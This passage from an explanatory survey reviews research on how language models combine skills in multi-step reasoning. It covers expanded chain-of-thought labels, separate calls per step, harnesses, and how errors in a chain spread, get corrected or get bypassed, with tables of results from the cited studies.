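Tests of agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment, can also separate what a model knows from what it chooses to do. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models to choose the next action in 19,663 situations and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situations. GPT-6.1 Sol chose a correct action 88% of the time. In 85% of the cases where it chose wrongly, it had answered all the factual questions correctly.

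GPT-6.1 Sol chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations where it answered all the questions correctly and in about 30% of the others, so misreading does contribute to wrong choices. Most of its errors would be expected to occur in situations it had read correctly, because those made up 94% of the total. That pattern therefore doesn't show that the model understands its situation and still selects the wrong operation. The researchers also point out that the facts they asked about don't always determine the right action.

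One test used generated situations in which the facts determine the action. Some of the faster models, which choose an action without writing any reasoning, could read every fact and choose perfectly when given the facts. Their accuracy still fell by 20 to 45 points when they had to do both at once. A short program that combined the models' own answers about the facts chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time, so the models lacked only the step that combines the two skills.

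Telling a model exactly which skills to use, and in what order, did not solve the problem in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026). The researchers trained small blocks of input numbers that each make a model perform one skill, such as shifting a row of digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. For 26647378, the shift gives 66473782 and the swap then gives 66747328. They put two blocks in front of the input in the right order, so the model did not have to choose the skills or their order.

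When the models had to produce the final digits in a single step, none of the seven averaged above 7.6% accuracy. When they applied one skill, wrote the result and applied the second skill in a fresh call, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. Most of the wrong answers on the digit tasks didn't match the result of applying either skill alone, unlike the single-skill answers that Liu and colleagues saw. The two skills seem to interfere with each other, even though each works by itself.

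These skills are unusual because the model acquires them through trained blocks rather than words or examples, and the researchers didn't test chain-of-thought. But the result shows that a model can fail to combine two skills for reasons unrelated to choosing the wrong skill. It also shows how well a model can do when the second call contains only the intermediate result and the remaining skill. In Liu and colleagues' chains, by contrast, the model still has the original query, both symbols and up to 70 examples in its context when it writes the second step.

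## Does labelling or separating the steps prevent wrong operations?

After a model has written "Poor Proud #", only the swap remains, but its prompt still contains examples of opposition, of swap and of the two together. We can label the examples to make it easier for the model to select the ones that apply to the current step. Alternatively, we can give each step its own call to the model, with a prompt that contains only what that step needs. Both remedies work fairly well, but someone has to divide the task into steps first.

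### Labelling the steps

Liu and colleagues' labelling method, expanded chain-of-thought, treats an example of a single skill as a composite example with a line missing. Every example in the prompt has the same three numbered lines, with "???" in place of a missing line.

| Example | Original form | Expanded form |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | * Dry Lie → Wet Stand | Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ??? |
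| Swap | Sad Less # → Less Sad | Step1: ???, Step2: Sad Less #, Step3: Less Sad |
| Both | * Rich Humble # → Poor Proud # → Proud Poor | Step1: * Rich Humble #, Step2: Poor Proud #, Step3: Proud Poor |

The step numbers label lines, not operations, so opposition leads from Step1 to Step2 and the swap leads from Step2 to Step3. After the model writes "Step2: Poor Proud #", the swap and composite examples show how to get to Step3, while the opposition examples have only "???" there. If models choose an operation by matching symbols, as the experiments with new symbols suggest, the labels give them a symbol that leads to the right examples.

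The next table shows the results for 30 examples of each single skill and 2 composite examples, averaged over the nine word tasks.

| Model | Expanded chain-of-thought | Change from ordinary chain-of-thought | Change from direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 47.5% | +5.3 | +14.9 |
| Llama 13B | 58.1% | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama 30B | 77.4% | +4.7 | +9.8 |
| Llama 65B | 75.7% | +11.7 | +12.3 |
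| Llama 2 7B | 47.9% | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | +4.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 87.2% | +9.6 | +6.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3% | +9.4 | +8.2 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 87.5% | +9.9 | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3% | −0.9 | +14.1 |
| DeepSeek distillation 8B | 75.1% | +14.4 | +16.9 |
| DeepSeek distillation 70B | 88.7% | +2.8 | +17.4 |

Expanded chain-of-thought was the best of the three formats for ten of the twelve models. Llama 2 7B did slightly better when it answered directly, and Llama 3.3 did slightly better with ordinary chain-of-thought, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On average, expanded chain-of-thought was 6.7 points more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought, which was only 3.1 points more accurate than direct answering.

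The expanded format also mostly removed the harm from extra single-skill examples. Most models did better with more of them in the prompt, though some smaller models still did slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues report how many answers were right, but not which errors disappeared, so we don't know how many wrong operations the labels prevented. With the labels, Llama 2 70B still got 12.8% of its answers wrong, compared with 22.4% with ordinary chain-of-thought. Some of the remaining errors may be wrong opposites rather than wrong operations.

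In an earlier attempt with simpler labels, Liu and colleagues tagged every example and the query as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite". This raised the accuracy of all nine models they tried, by 0.1 to 11.4 points, but extra single-skill examples still did harm. Apparently, telling a model that an example shows only one skill is not enough, and it helps to show where that skill fits into the chain.

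The evidence for this is indirect, because the tagged prompts had five composite examples instead of two, and the expanded format numbers the lines, gives every example the same number of lines and marks the gaps all at once. A good test, which Liu and colleagues didn't try, would be to number the lines wrongly, for example by presenting the swap as the move from Step1 to Step2. If accuracy stayed high, the benefit would have to come from the uniform layout and not from matching examples to steps.

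*Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier prompting method, showed models the basic skills together with composite examples that build on them. With as few as two such examples, the models solved problems that needed new combinations of skills almost perfectly on a broad range of tasks. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that examples of single skills do harm. A likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' composite examples connect each skill to its use, whereas Liu and colleagues' ordinary prompts leave the model to find the connection. But the two studies used different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

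Ordinary writing often contains such labels too. Liu and colleagues give the example of a proof that says "by the Pythagorean Theorem" before a step. They suggest using language models to add more labels to training text, but they haven't tested this.

### How many examples does a learner need?

Liu and colleagues designed the expanded format after proving two results about how many examples are enough to learn a composite task. If the task applies T skills in order, each drawn from |H| possible skills, there are |H|ᵀ possible sequences.

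Proposition 1 is about a learner that sees only questions and final answers. It picks any sequence that fits all of its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will be wrong on at most a share ε of new questions if it has seen

k ≥ (T ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

composite examples. The reason is that a sequence that is wrong more often than ε has at most a (1 − ε)ᵏ chance of fitting k random examples. To be safe, the learner needs enough examples to rule out every bad sequence among the |H|ᵀ possible ones. The logarithm of |H|ᵀ is T ln|H|, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of steps.

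Theorem 1 is about a learner that knows which step each example belongs to. It can work out the steps one at a time, and at each step it has only |H| possibilities to choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will find every skill if it has

k ≥ (ln|H| + ln(T/δ)) / ε₀

examples of each step. Here ε₀ measures how easy the skills are to tell apart: any two of them must give different answers on more than that share of inputs. T now appears only inside a logarithm, because the learner merely has to be a little surer of each step when there are more steps to get right. (The appendix states a requirement twice as large, but its proof supports this one.)

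For example, take 100 possible skills, δ = 0.05, and ε = ε₀ = 0.1.

| Steps in the task | Composite examples with final answers only | Examples of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 123 | 83 |
| 10 | 491 | 100 |
| 20 | 951 | 106 |

The middle column guarantees at most 10% errors, while the right-hand column guarantees exactly the right sequence, but only if no two skills are nearly alike.

They also count different kinds of example. A complete chain includes an example of every step, so 100 chains are enough for a ten-step task, even without single-skill examples. A learner with only single-skill examples needs 100 for each step, or 1,000 in total, which is more than the 491 composite examples in the middle column. So the large saving for a single task comes from seeing the intermediate results. Single-skill examples save effort only if the learner can reuse them for other tasks.

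Both results show that a suitable learning method exists, but not that a language model learns this way. The method in the proofs compares every possible skill or sequence with the examples. A pretrained model starts with a large advantage because it has already learned what opposites are and only has to connect them with a symbol. Llama 3.3 got 92% right with two ordinary chains in its prompt, far fewer than the theorem requires.

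### Solving the easier parts first

Giving each step its own call also dates from the early days of chain-of-thought. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model break a problem into easier ones and then solve them in order. Their tests included a version of SCAN, Lake and Baroni's set of commands, in which the test commands produce longer sequences of actions than the training commands.

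*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". In the first stage, the model divides this into four easier commands:

1. look right
2. look around right
3. look around right thrice
4. walk twice

In the second stage, a program asks the model to translate "look right" into actions, adds the answer to the prompt, and then asks for "look around right". It continues until the model has translated the whole command. Eight solved examples show how to divide a command and fourteen show how to translate one.

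Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of prompting OpenAI's models of the time.

| Model | Least-to-most | Chain-of-thought | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 99.7% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 76.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| code-davinci-001 | 60.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same fourteen translation examples, with their written reasoning. It lacked only the division into easier commands, so that division and the separate calls that follow from it must account for the improvement. With all three methods, the models could write repeated actions in a short form such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded. So no method failed just because the model lost count in a long list of actions.

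The best model made only 13 mistakes, and 7 of them were wrong operations. In SCAN, "A after B" means doing B first. Given "run opposite left thrice after run around left twice", the model translated both halves correctly but joined them as if "after" were "and", which put them in the wrong order. Separate calls made wrong operations rare, but a model can still choose the wrong one in the call that combines the results.

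These calls are also only partly separate, because every prompt keeps the fourteen examples and all the earlier answers. This helps when the next problem builds on the last one, but it leaves a lot of material that can mislead the model.

On another task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. It could build the answer by adding one letter at a time to the answer for a shorter list. With lists of twelve words, the model got 74% right with least-to-most prompting and 32% with chain-of-thought, or 38% when chain-of-thought had eight solved examples instead of two. Most of the remaining errors came from dropping or repeating a letter while joining. If those errors were independent, 74% accuracy would mean that each join was correct about 97% of the time. Giving each step its own call doesn't stop such small errors from adding up.

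The prompts also gave the models a lot of help. A grammar of only 20 rules generates all of SCAN's commands, and Zhou and colleagues needed to know it to choose their fourteen examples, which cover everything the commands can mean.

### One call against two

*When Skills Fail to Compose* separates the steps more strictly. It trains blocks of 20 input vectors, known as soft prompts, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. For the tasks on rows of digits, the researchers trained each block next to operations the model could already perform, but never next to another new block.

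They also used short records containing a name, a city and a total. One skill adds 5 to the total and another doubles it. The table compares a single call containing both blocks with two calls containing one block each.

| Task | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
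| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The one low score for two calls, 88.2%, occurred because a block failed to learn its skill in one of that model's three training runs. Without that run, the score is 98.1%.

These results show that the models had both skills and could apply the second to the output of the first, but they don't show exactly what goes wrong in a single call. The researchers caution that two calls add computation and an explicit intermediate result. Using two calls also means the model no longer has the first block in its input when it applies the second. Any of these differences could help.

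Telling these apart would require a test in which the model writes the intermediate result within a single call, with both blocks still in its context. The researchers didn't run that test, although it would be the closest to Liu and colleagues' chains.

Other experiments in the paper do show that the shared context is at least part of the problem. One used only one digit skill and changed only the position numbers, as if 20 tokens stood between the block and the digits. In 63 of 66 cases, the skill's effect on the output almost disappeared, even though the model had no other task. So a block can stop working merely because it is in an unfamiliar position, and adding a second block to the same call moves it to such a position.

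But position is only part of the explanation. The researchers retrained the blocks with random vectors or neutral text between them, so that the blocks learned to tolerate insertions. On the smallest Qwen model, every skill then worked perfectly by itself, but median accuracy for pairs of skills in a single call was still only 0.3%.

A lack of computation isn't a sufficient explanation either, since a single call can be enough to combine a digit skill with a familiar operation. When the digit skills were paired with the familiar operations that had been next to them in training, median single-call accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models.

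The success was also specific to the blocks trained together and did not generalize to the operations they performed. The researchers trained some skills next to another learned block, and the pairs reached a median accuracy of 98% on one model and 95% on another. When they replaced the partner with a different block that performed the same operation just as well, accuracy fell to 13% and 0.5%.

The errors don't suggest a single cause. With records, 60% to 72% of outputs contained the first edit, but only 10% to 30% contained the second. With digits, a minority of wrong answers matched a single skill, and those more often lacked the first skill. A reminder of the step the model tends to skip would therefore have to be different for each task.

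The researchers also wrote the record skills as ordinary documents, each with a procedure and two worked examples. With these, the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well in one call as in two for 17 of 29 pairs. It still did clearly worse in one call on all six pairs where the order of the operations matters. For example, if the total is 12, adding 5 and then doubling gives 34, while doubling first gives 29. This suggests separate calls can still be worthwhile for skills described in words, at least on small models.

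For opposition and swap, a second call could contain just "Poor Proud #" and a few examples of swapping. The model would be very unlikely to apply opposition again, because the prompt would contain neither the * nor any example of opposition. But this wouldn't show that the model had learned to choose the swap, because whoever wrote the second prompt would have made that choice.

The price in time was moderate. Two calls took between 1.6 and 2.1 times as long as one.

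### Supplying the questions

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, applied the same idea to two-hop questions about a pair of documents, often in different languages. In one example, the question is which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* held. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one lists her position as chief of protocol.

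They looked at the questions that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, got wrong. Depending on the languages involved, it had answered both sub-questions correctly in 3% to 18% of these cases. To see whether separate steps would help, they used three calls:

1. The model answers the first sub-question (who played Corliss Archer?).
2. The researchers put that answer into the second sub-question (which position did Shirley Temple hold?), and the model answers it.
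3. The model sees both sub-questions with its answers, and answers the original question.

On the questions where the model had failed only at combining the facts, this raised the average score from 7.2 to 39.8 out of 100. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The starting score was bound to be low because the researchers had picked these questions for their wrong answers. Telling the model to think step by step is a fairer comparison, and it helped less, both on these questions and on the full set.

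The score remained surprisingly low. The model had already shown that it could answer both sub-questions, and the answer to the second is the answer to the whole question, so the last call needed to do little more than repeat it. Putting the correct answers to both sub-questions into the prompt made little further difference on these cases. Some of the shortfall may come from scoring, since an answer in the wrong language or with extra words loses points. But the model may also have often failed to carry forward a correct answer that was in its prompt.

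Meng and colleagues use this to estimate how much a model could gain if it always knew which questions to ask. They don't offer it as a practical method, because the dataset supplies the sub-questions.

### Letting the model divide the work

To handle new tasks, a system has to find the steps itself. Developers usually run a model inside a harness, a program that controls what text the model receives in each call and what happens to its answer. In many harnesses, the prompt contains the model's whole history and grows with every action, so a long task gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

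*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studied harnesses that keep each call short and familiar, even when the whole task is new. The one that did best, the recursive language model, keeps the long input outside the main model's prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to fresh calls and combines the answers. A task eight times as long needs more calls, but each call can look much like those for the shorter task.

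The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. With this harness, its scores on the long tasks rose along with its scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model learned the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. The main model's actions on long tasks resembled its successful actions in training. In a task where the researchers could check the smaller calls, the calls were about as accurate on long inputs as on short ones. The researchers didn't check whether the smaller calls resembled anything in the model's original training data.

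A harness doesn't help a model that divides the work badly. The next table gives the average score over eight harder benchmarks, most with very long inputs.

| Model | No harness | Recursive harness, no extra training | Recursive harness, best training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.6 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 46.1 | 58.5 |

The older model did worse with the harness until it had further training. The newer one did better with it immediately, and improved further after training on examples of how to divide the work.

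The most direct test of a fresh context used 87 tasks that the trained version of Qwen3.8-27B solved 97.5% of the time. The researchers put four of them in a row, so that the model saw each task only after it had solved the one before. If earlier tasks had no effect on later ones, it should have solved all four about 90% of the time (0.975⁴), or perhaps slightly less, since the researchers chose tasks on which it had done well. Here is how often it actually solved all four:

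| Setting | All four solved |
|---|---|
| One continuous session | 55.2% |
| With a hint to hand the remaining tasks to a new copy of the harness | 47.2% |
| After training to hand them over | 77.5% |

Earlier material in the session seems to have done considerable harm, and starting afresh after each task undid more than half of that harm. This shows that a model can fail at something it can do almost perfectly, just because of what else is in its context. However, these tasks don't build on each other's results, so this isn't composition in the sense of f(g(x)).

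The hint made things worse, so a model needs a method for splitting up a task as well as permission to do so. In this study, the method came largely from another model. For each of the eight benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used sample tasks and earlier attempts to propose a program for solving the tasks, then built easier practice tasks that the same program would solve. Zhang and colleagues gave the programs as hints to a model working on the practice tasks, and trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 of the resulting solutions.

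## What happens to the rest of the chain after a wrong step?

Labels and separate calls make wrong steps rarer, but a long enough chain will still contain some. The simplest estimate of what they cost assumes that every step is right with the same probability p, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never repairs an error. The probability that all n steps are right is then

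pⁿ.

With p = 0.97, a chain of ten steps is right about 74% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | Length at which half the chains are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that a small gain in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by ten. In one of their tests, the reasoning model GPT-5 looked up and added 2,176 numbers in a single answer and was right at least 80% of the time. Under the simple model, that is about one error in 10,000 steps.

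If a model selects the right operation 98% of the time and executes it correctly 99% of the time, p, the chance that it gets a step right, is about 97%. It would then get ten steps in a row right about 74% of the time. Perfect execution would raise that to only 82%, because the selection errors would remain.

Real chains can do worse or better than the simple model predicts. An error can make further errors more likely, but language models can also repair or ignore it.

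### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model never has to choose an operation. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. For example, if the total is 57 and "doubt" is paired with −64, the new total is −7.

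When answering directly, most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns more than half the time.

To test whether earlier errors contributed to later ones, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as right if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't count again at every later turn.

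Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a conversation full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but even they did worse when it contained errors.

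However, self-conditioning can't explain why error-free runs end so early, because the model's context contains no errors until it makes its first one. The effect matters after that, when the model has to recover or when each later step has value on its own.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar pattern in errors that models made without interference. In the main task, models rearranged a list by swapping neighbouring items. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This is weaker evidence that one error causes the next, because errors will also cluster in harder puzzles. Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by changing the history directly.

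If one wrong step is enough to fail a task, only the 3.1% error rate per step matters, because errors after the first don't change the outcome. At that rate, all ten steps of a ten-step chain would be right about 73% of the time (0.969¹⁰).

The error rate may also rise as the chain gets longer, even if every step so far is right. Guo and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's results with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. At those rates, the chance of an error-free chain falls to half after about 22 steps, compared with 34 at a constant 2%. They estimated the rates from how often GPT-4o solved puzzles of different lengths, not by counting errors at each position, so the numbers are only rough.

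### Does written reasoning stop errors from spreading?

Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary chain-of-thought did not remove self-conditioning in the Gemma 3 models they tested. They changed totals in the history and generated flawed reasoning to match, since changing only the totals would have left correct reasoning next to wrong answers. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. They treat this result cautiously because a wrong total can come from a wrong lookup or a wrong addition, and they did not control how often each occurred.

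Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, did much better. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The Gemma models could see all their earlier reasoning, while the Qwen models could see only their earlier answers. The Qwen models' reasoning also didn't refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the errors by recalculating the total from scratch. They may be no better at continuing correctly from a wrong intermediate result.

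Another experiment supports this explanation. Gemma 3 12B, without a thinking mode, also performed better for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total and the next word. Asking models to check their previous answers was less successful. It helped Gemma at first but filled its context with text, and the Qwen thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

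### Carrying an error forward, correcting it or ignoring it

A wrong step doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, drew each calculation as a graph that connects every intermediate value to the values it comes from. They then compared the models' written work with the graph and distinguished three types of error:

- **Local error:** the inputs are right, but the model gets the wrong result from them.
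- **Propagation error:** the model executes the step correctly, but at least one input is wrong.
- **Restoration error:** the result is right, although the written calculation would not produce it.

Suppose a model turns "* Rich Humble #" into "Poor Meek #", which contains a local error because the expected opposite of "humble" is "proud". If it then swaps the words and writes "Meek Poor", it has made a propagation error. If it instead writes "Proud Poor", it has made a restoration error. That answer is right, but the model can't have obtained it by swapping the words in its middle line.

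Restoration errors were common in the GPT models that Dziri and colleagues tested. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of their correct answers had at least one error in the written work. The researchers argued that models of that time relied heavily on matching patterns from training instead of following the procedure.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) deliberately introduced errors to measure how often they affect the answer. They started with 7,691 problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly in at least three steps, and made 21,238 chains from its solutions. In each chain, they altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model silently bypassed the error in 45.3% of the chains, corrected it in 26.9%, and carried it forward to a wrong answer in 27.8%.

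The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Accuracy before any alteration | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

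The line between bypassing and correcting an error is very uncertain. Another model, Claude Haiku, classified the chains that simple rules couldn't, and its instructions were to count some cases as corrections even if the continuation never mentioned the error. Among chains that ended in the right answer, the share classified as bypassed ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of those instructions. Two people labelled a sample of 500 chains and judged that the model had ignored the error in 86 of the 119 cases that the study had counted as corrections. The true correction rate is therefore probably well below 26.9%.

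The share carried forward is more reliable, because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. But it is probably too high for BIG-Bench Hard, where automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong.

Jia and Mu conclude that a model depends more on its written steps when a task is hard for it. When they made the same type of alteration on two tasks, changing a number in a step, Gemma carried the error forward in 8.6% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The size of the change hardly mattered, since adding just 1 to a number in the harder task led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time. The type of alteration could also explain part of the difference between tests, because most alterations on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard asserted a false claim, such as a wrong option, instead of changing a calculation.

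On an easy word problem, the model can work out the answer again from the question, so a wrong step in the chain does little harm. On a long calculation, the model needs the intermediate result and can't quickly recompute it. Wrong steps therefore do more harm on the tasks where chain-of-thought helps most.

The position of the error made a smaller difference. Gemma carried forward 33.5% of errors that came a quarter of the way through the chain, where they had more later steps to affect, and 22.5% of errors that came three-quarters of the way through.

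Other models gave different results on the same tests. The table shows how often each carried the error forward.

| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek distillation 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests before any alteration, which fits the idea that a model relies on its chain when a task is hard for it. The DeepSeek distillation, which had learned from a reasoning model, carried errors forward much less often, even though its accuracy was low on two of the tests. Its sample was smaller and included only longer chains, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other two models.

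*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) also found large differences between models. Arithmetic errors in intermediate steps lowered accuracy by 18% on average, but by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 58% for Ministral 3B.

A model may fail to correct an error in its own answer even when it could easily recognise the same error elsewhere. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), researchers inserted the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 into a model's answer, and the model stopped without correcting it. When the same claim was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer is 2. So a low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't recognise the errors.

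### How reasoning models recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, carried out a larger test on nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and let the model continue eight times from each. Some interruptions were harmless, such as a correct step by another model. Others added random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step or a false mathematical fact.

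A model counted as having recovered if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models nearly always recovered in mathematics, science and logic. Larger models usually did better, and early interruptions did more harm than later ones. The two strongest models still got more than 99% right after up to five wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning.

The test was easier than it appears from these numbers. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that recovery is easiest on such problems. Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been correct. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step correctly sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original. The false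 facts are a better test, and the models recovered from those about equally well.

The models often responded to an interruption by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." In uninterrupted reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most interruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Expressing doubt seems to help models recover from wrong steps. In one experiment, another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, keeping the content but removing many of the expressions of doubt. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident style. For most models, the reasoning became much shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention. But paraphrasing also changes other aspects of the style, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause.

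In a separate test on the logic problems, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each interruption. This raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point on average when the interruption was a wrong step, but by up to 20.5 points when it was the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. Perhaps the models already detected most wrong steps without the added word.

Recovery also lengthens the chain. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote between 9% and 32% more than they had originally. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much.

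Recovery depended far more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, recovered 97.1% of the time when it continued interrupted reasoning that the smallest model had started. The smallest model recovered only 67.1% of the time when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, and 65.3% when it continued its own.

### Wrong values and wrong operations

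Most of these experiments insert a wrong value or a false claim into the chain. A model can then apply the right operation to the wrong value, which is different from choosing the wrong operation.

A wrong value can spread through the rest of a chain without causing any wrong operations. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, process a long series of records and write down how many it had seen so far. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the counts in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The model had continued to add 1 at every step.

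When Serval stated the correct count before every later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder worked less reliably in a related experiment, where irrelevant text had made the model lose count.

In other tasks, a wrong intermediate result can cause a wrong operation. If a model turns "* Rich Humble #" into "* Poor Proud #", it has found the right opposites but failed to remove the *. A model that read that line accurately would then take the opposites again. The error in Liu and colleagues' example is different, because the middle line there was completely correct.

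Guo and colleagues classify 27% of the failures as "operator misapplication", which they define as having the right intention but executing it incorrectly, so this figure isn't evidence that models choose the wrong operation. Dziri and colleagues' term "local error" covers both choosing the wrong operation and executing the right one incorrectly, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Gemma carried the error forward on GSM8K in 2.6% of 1,714 cases where the researchers changed an operator, such as + to −, and in 8.6% of 475 cases where they changed a number. This doesn't establish that wrong operations are easier to repair, because changing the operator may have left the original result in place, and the model could then use that result and ignore the faulty symbol. A model that selects the wrong operation itself usually also writes the result of that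 operation. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also included switched operators, misplaced decimal points and changed phrases among its alterations.

The compounding formula also applies to wrong operations, as long as p accounts for errors in choosing the operation. But the formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is less plausible here. If a misleading example in the prompt causes a model to choose the wrong operation once, it could do so again at the next step, because the example is still there.

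The findings on how errors carry forward should also apply, to some extent, when a model performs the wrong operation. Once the model has written the result, later steps start from a wrong value, whatever its cause. In Rahmani's study of code, for example, the values the model computed for a wrong line became the input to the next step.

Models may not correct wrong operations as often as wrong values. A wrong number may contradict the question directly, and a model can catch a miscalculation by repeating the calculation. But if it subtracts correctly where it should have added, repeating the calculation gives the same result. To find the error, it has to check the question to see which operation the step required.

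Self-conditioning on wrong operations, where one wrong choice makes another more likely, remains untested. Sinha and colleagues' task can't test it because the task always uses the same operation. The effect seems plausible for models that learn operations from examples, because a wrong step in the context could act as one more example to follow. Testing it would require histories in which the model selects the wrong operation but executes it correctly. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) corrupts solutions in training data in ways that would suit such a test, including swapped operators, forgotten steps and added steps (applying opposition a second time would be an added step).

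In the running example, the model has little chance to recover, because the wrong operation comes in the last step. The line after "Shrink Disrespect #" is the answer, so a model that writes "Respect Grow" there can recover only if it continues past the point where its examples stop. In Jia and Mu's experiments, the altered chains stopped no later than three-quarters of the way through, which left the model room to correct the error or work around it.

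## When does answering directly beat chain-of-thought?

Answering directly can be more accurate than chain-of-thought when the model first has to infer the rule from examples, or when it already does the task well without written steps. Chain-of-thought tends to help when the model can identify which operations a task needs and has to carry them out in order. Most of the known losses from chain-of-thought don't seem to come from a failure to combine skills.

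### Where written steps pay off

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answering from 110 papers. On average, chain-of-thought raised scores by 14.2 points on tasks that require manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without.

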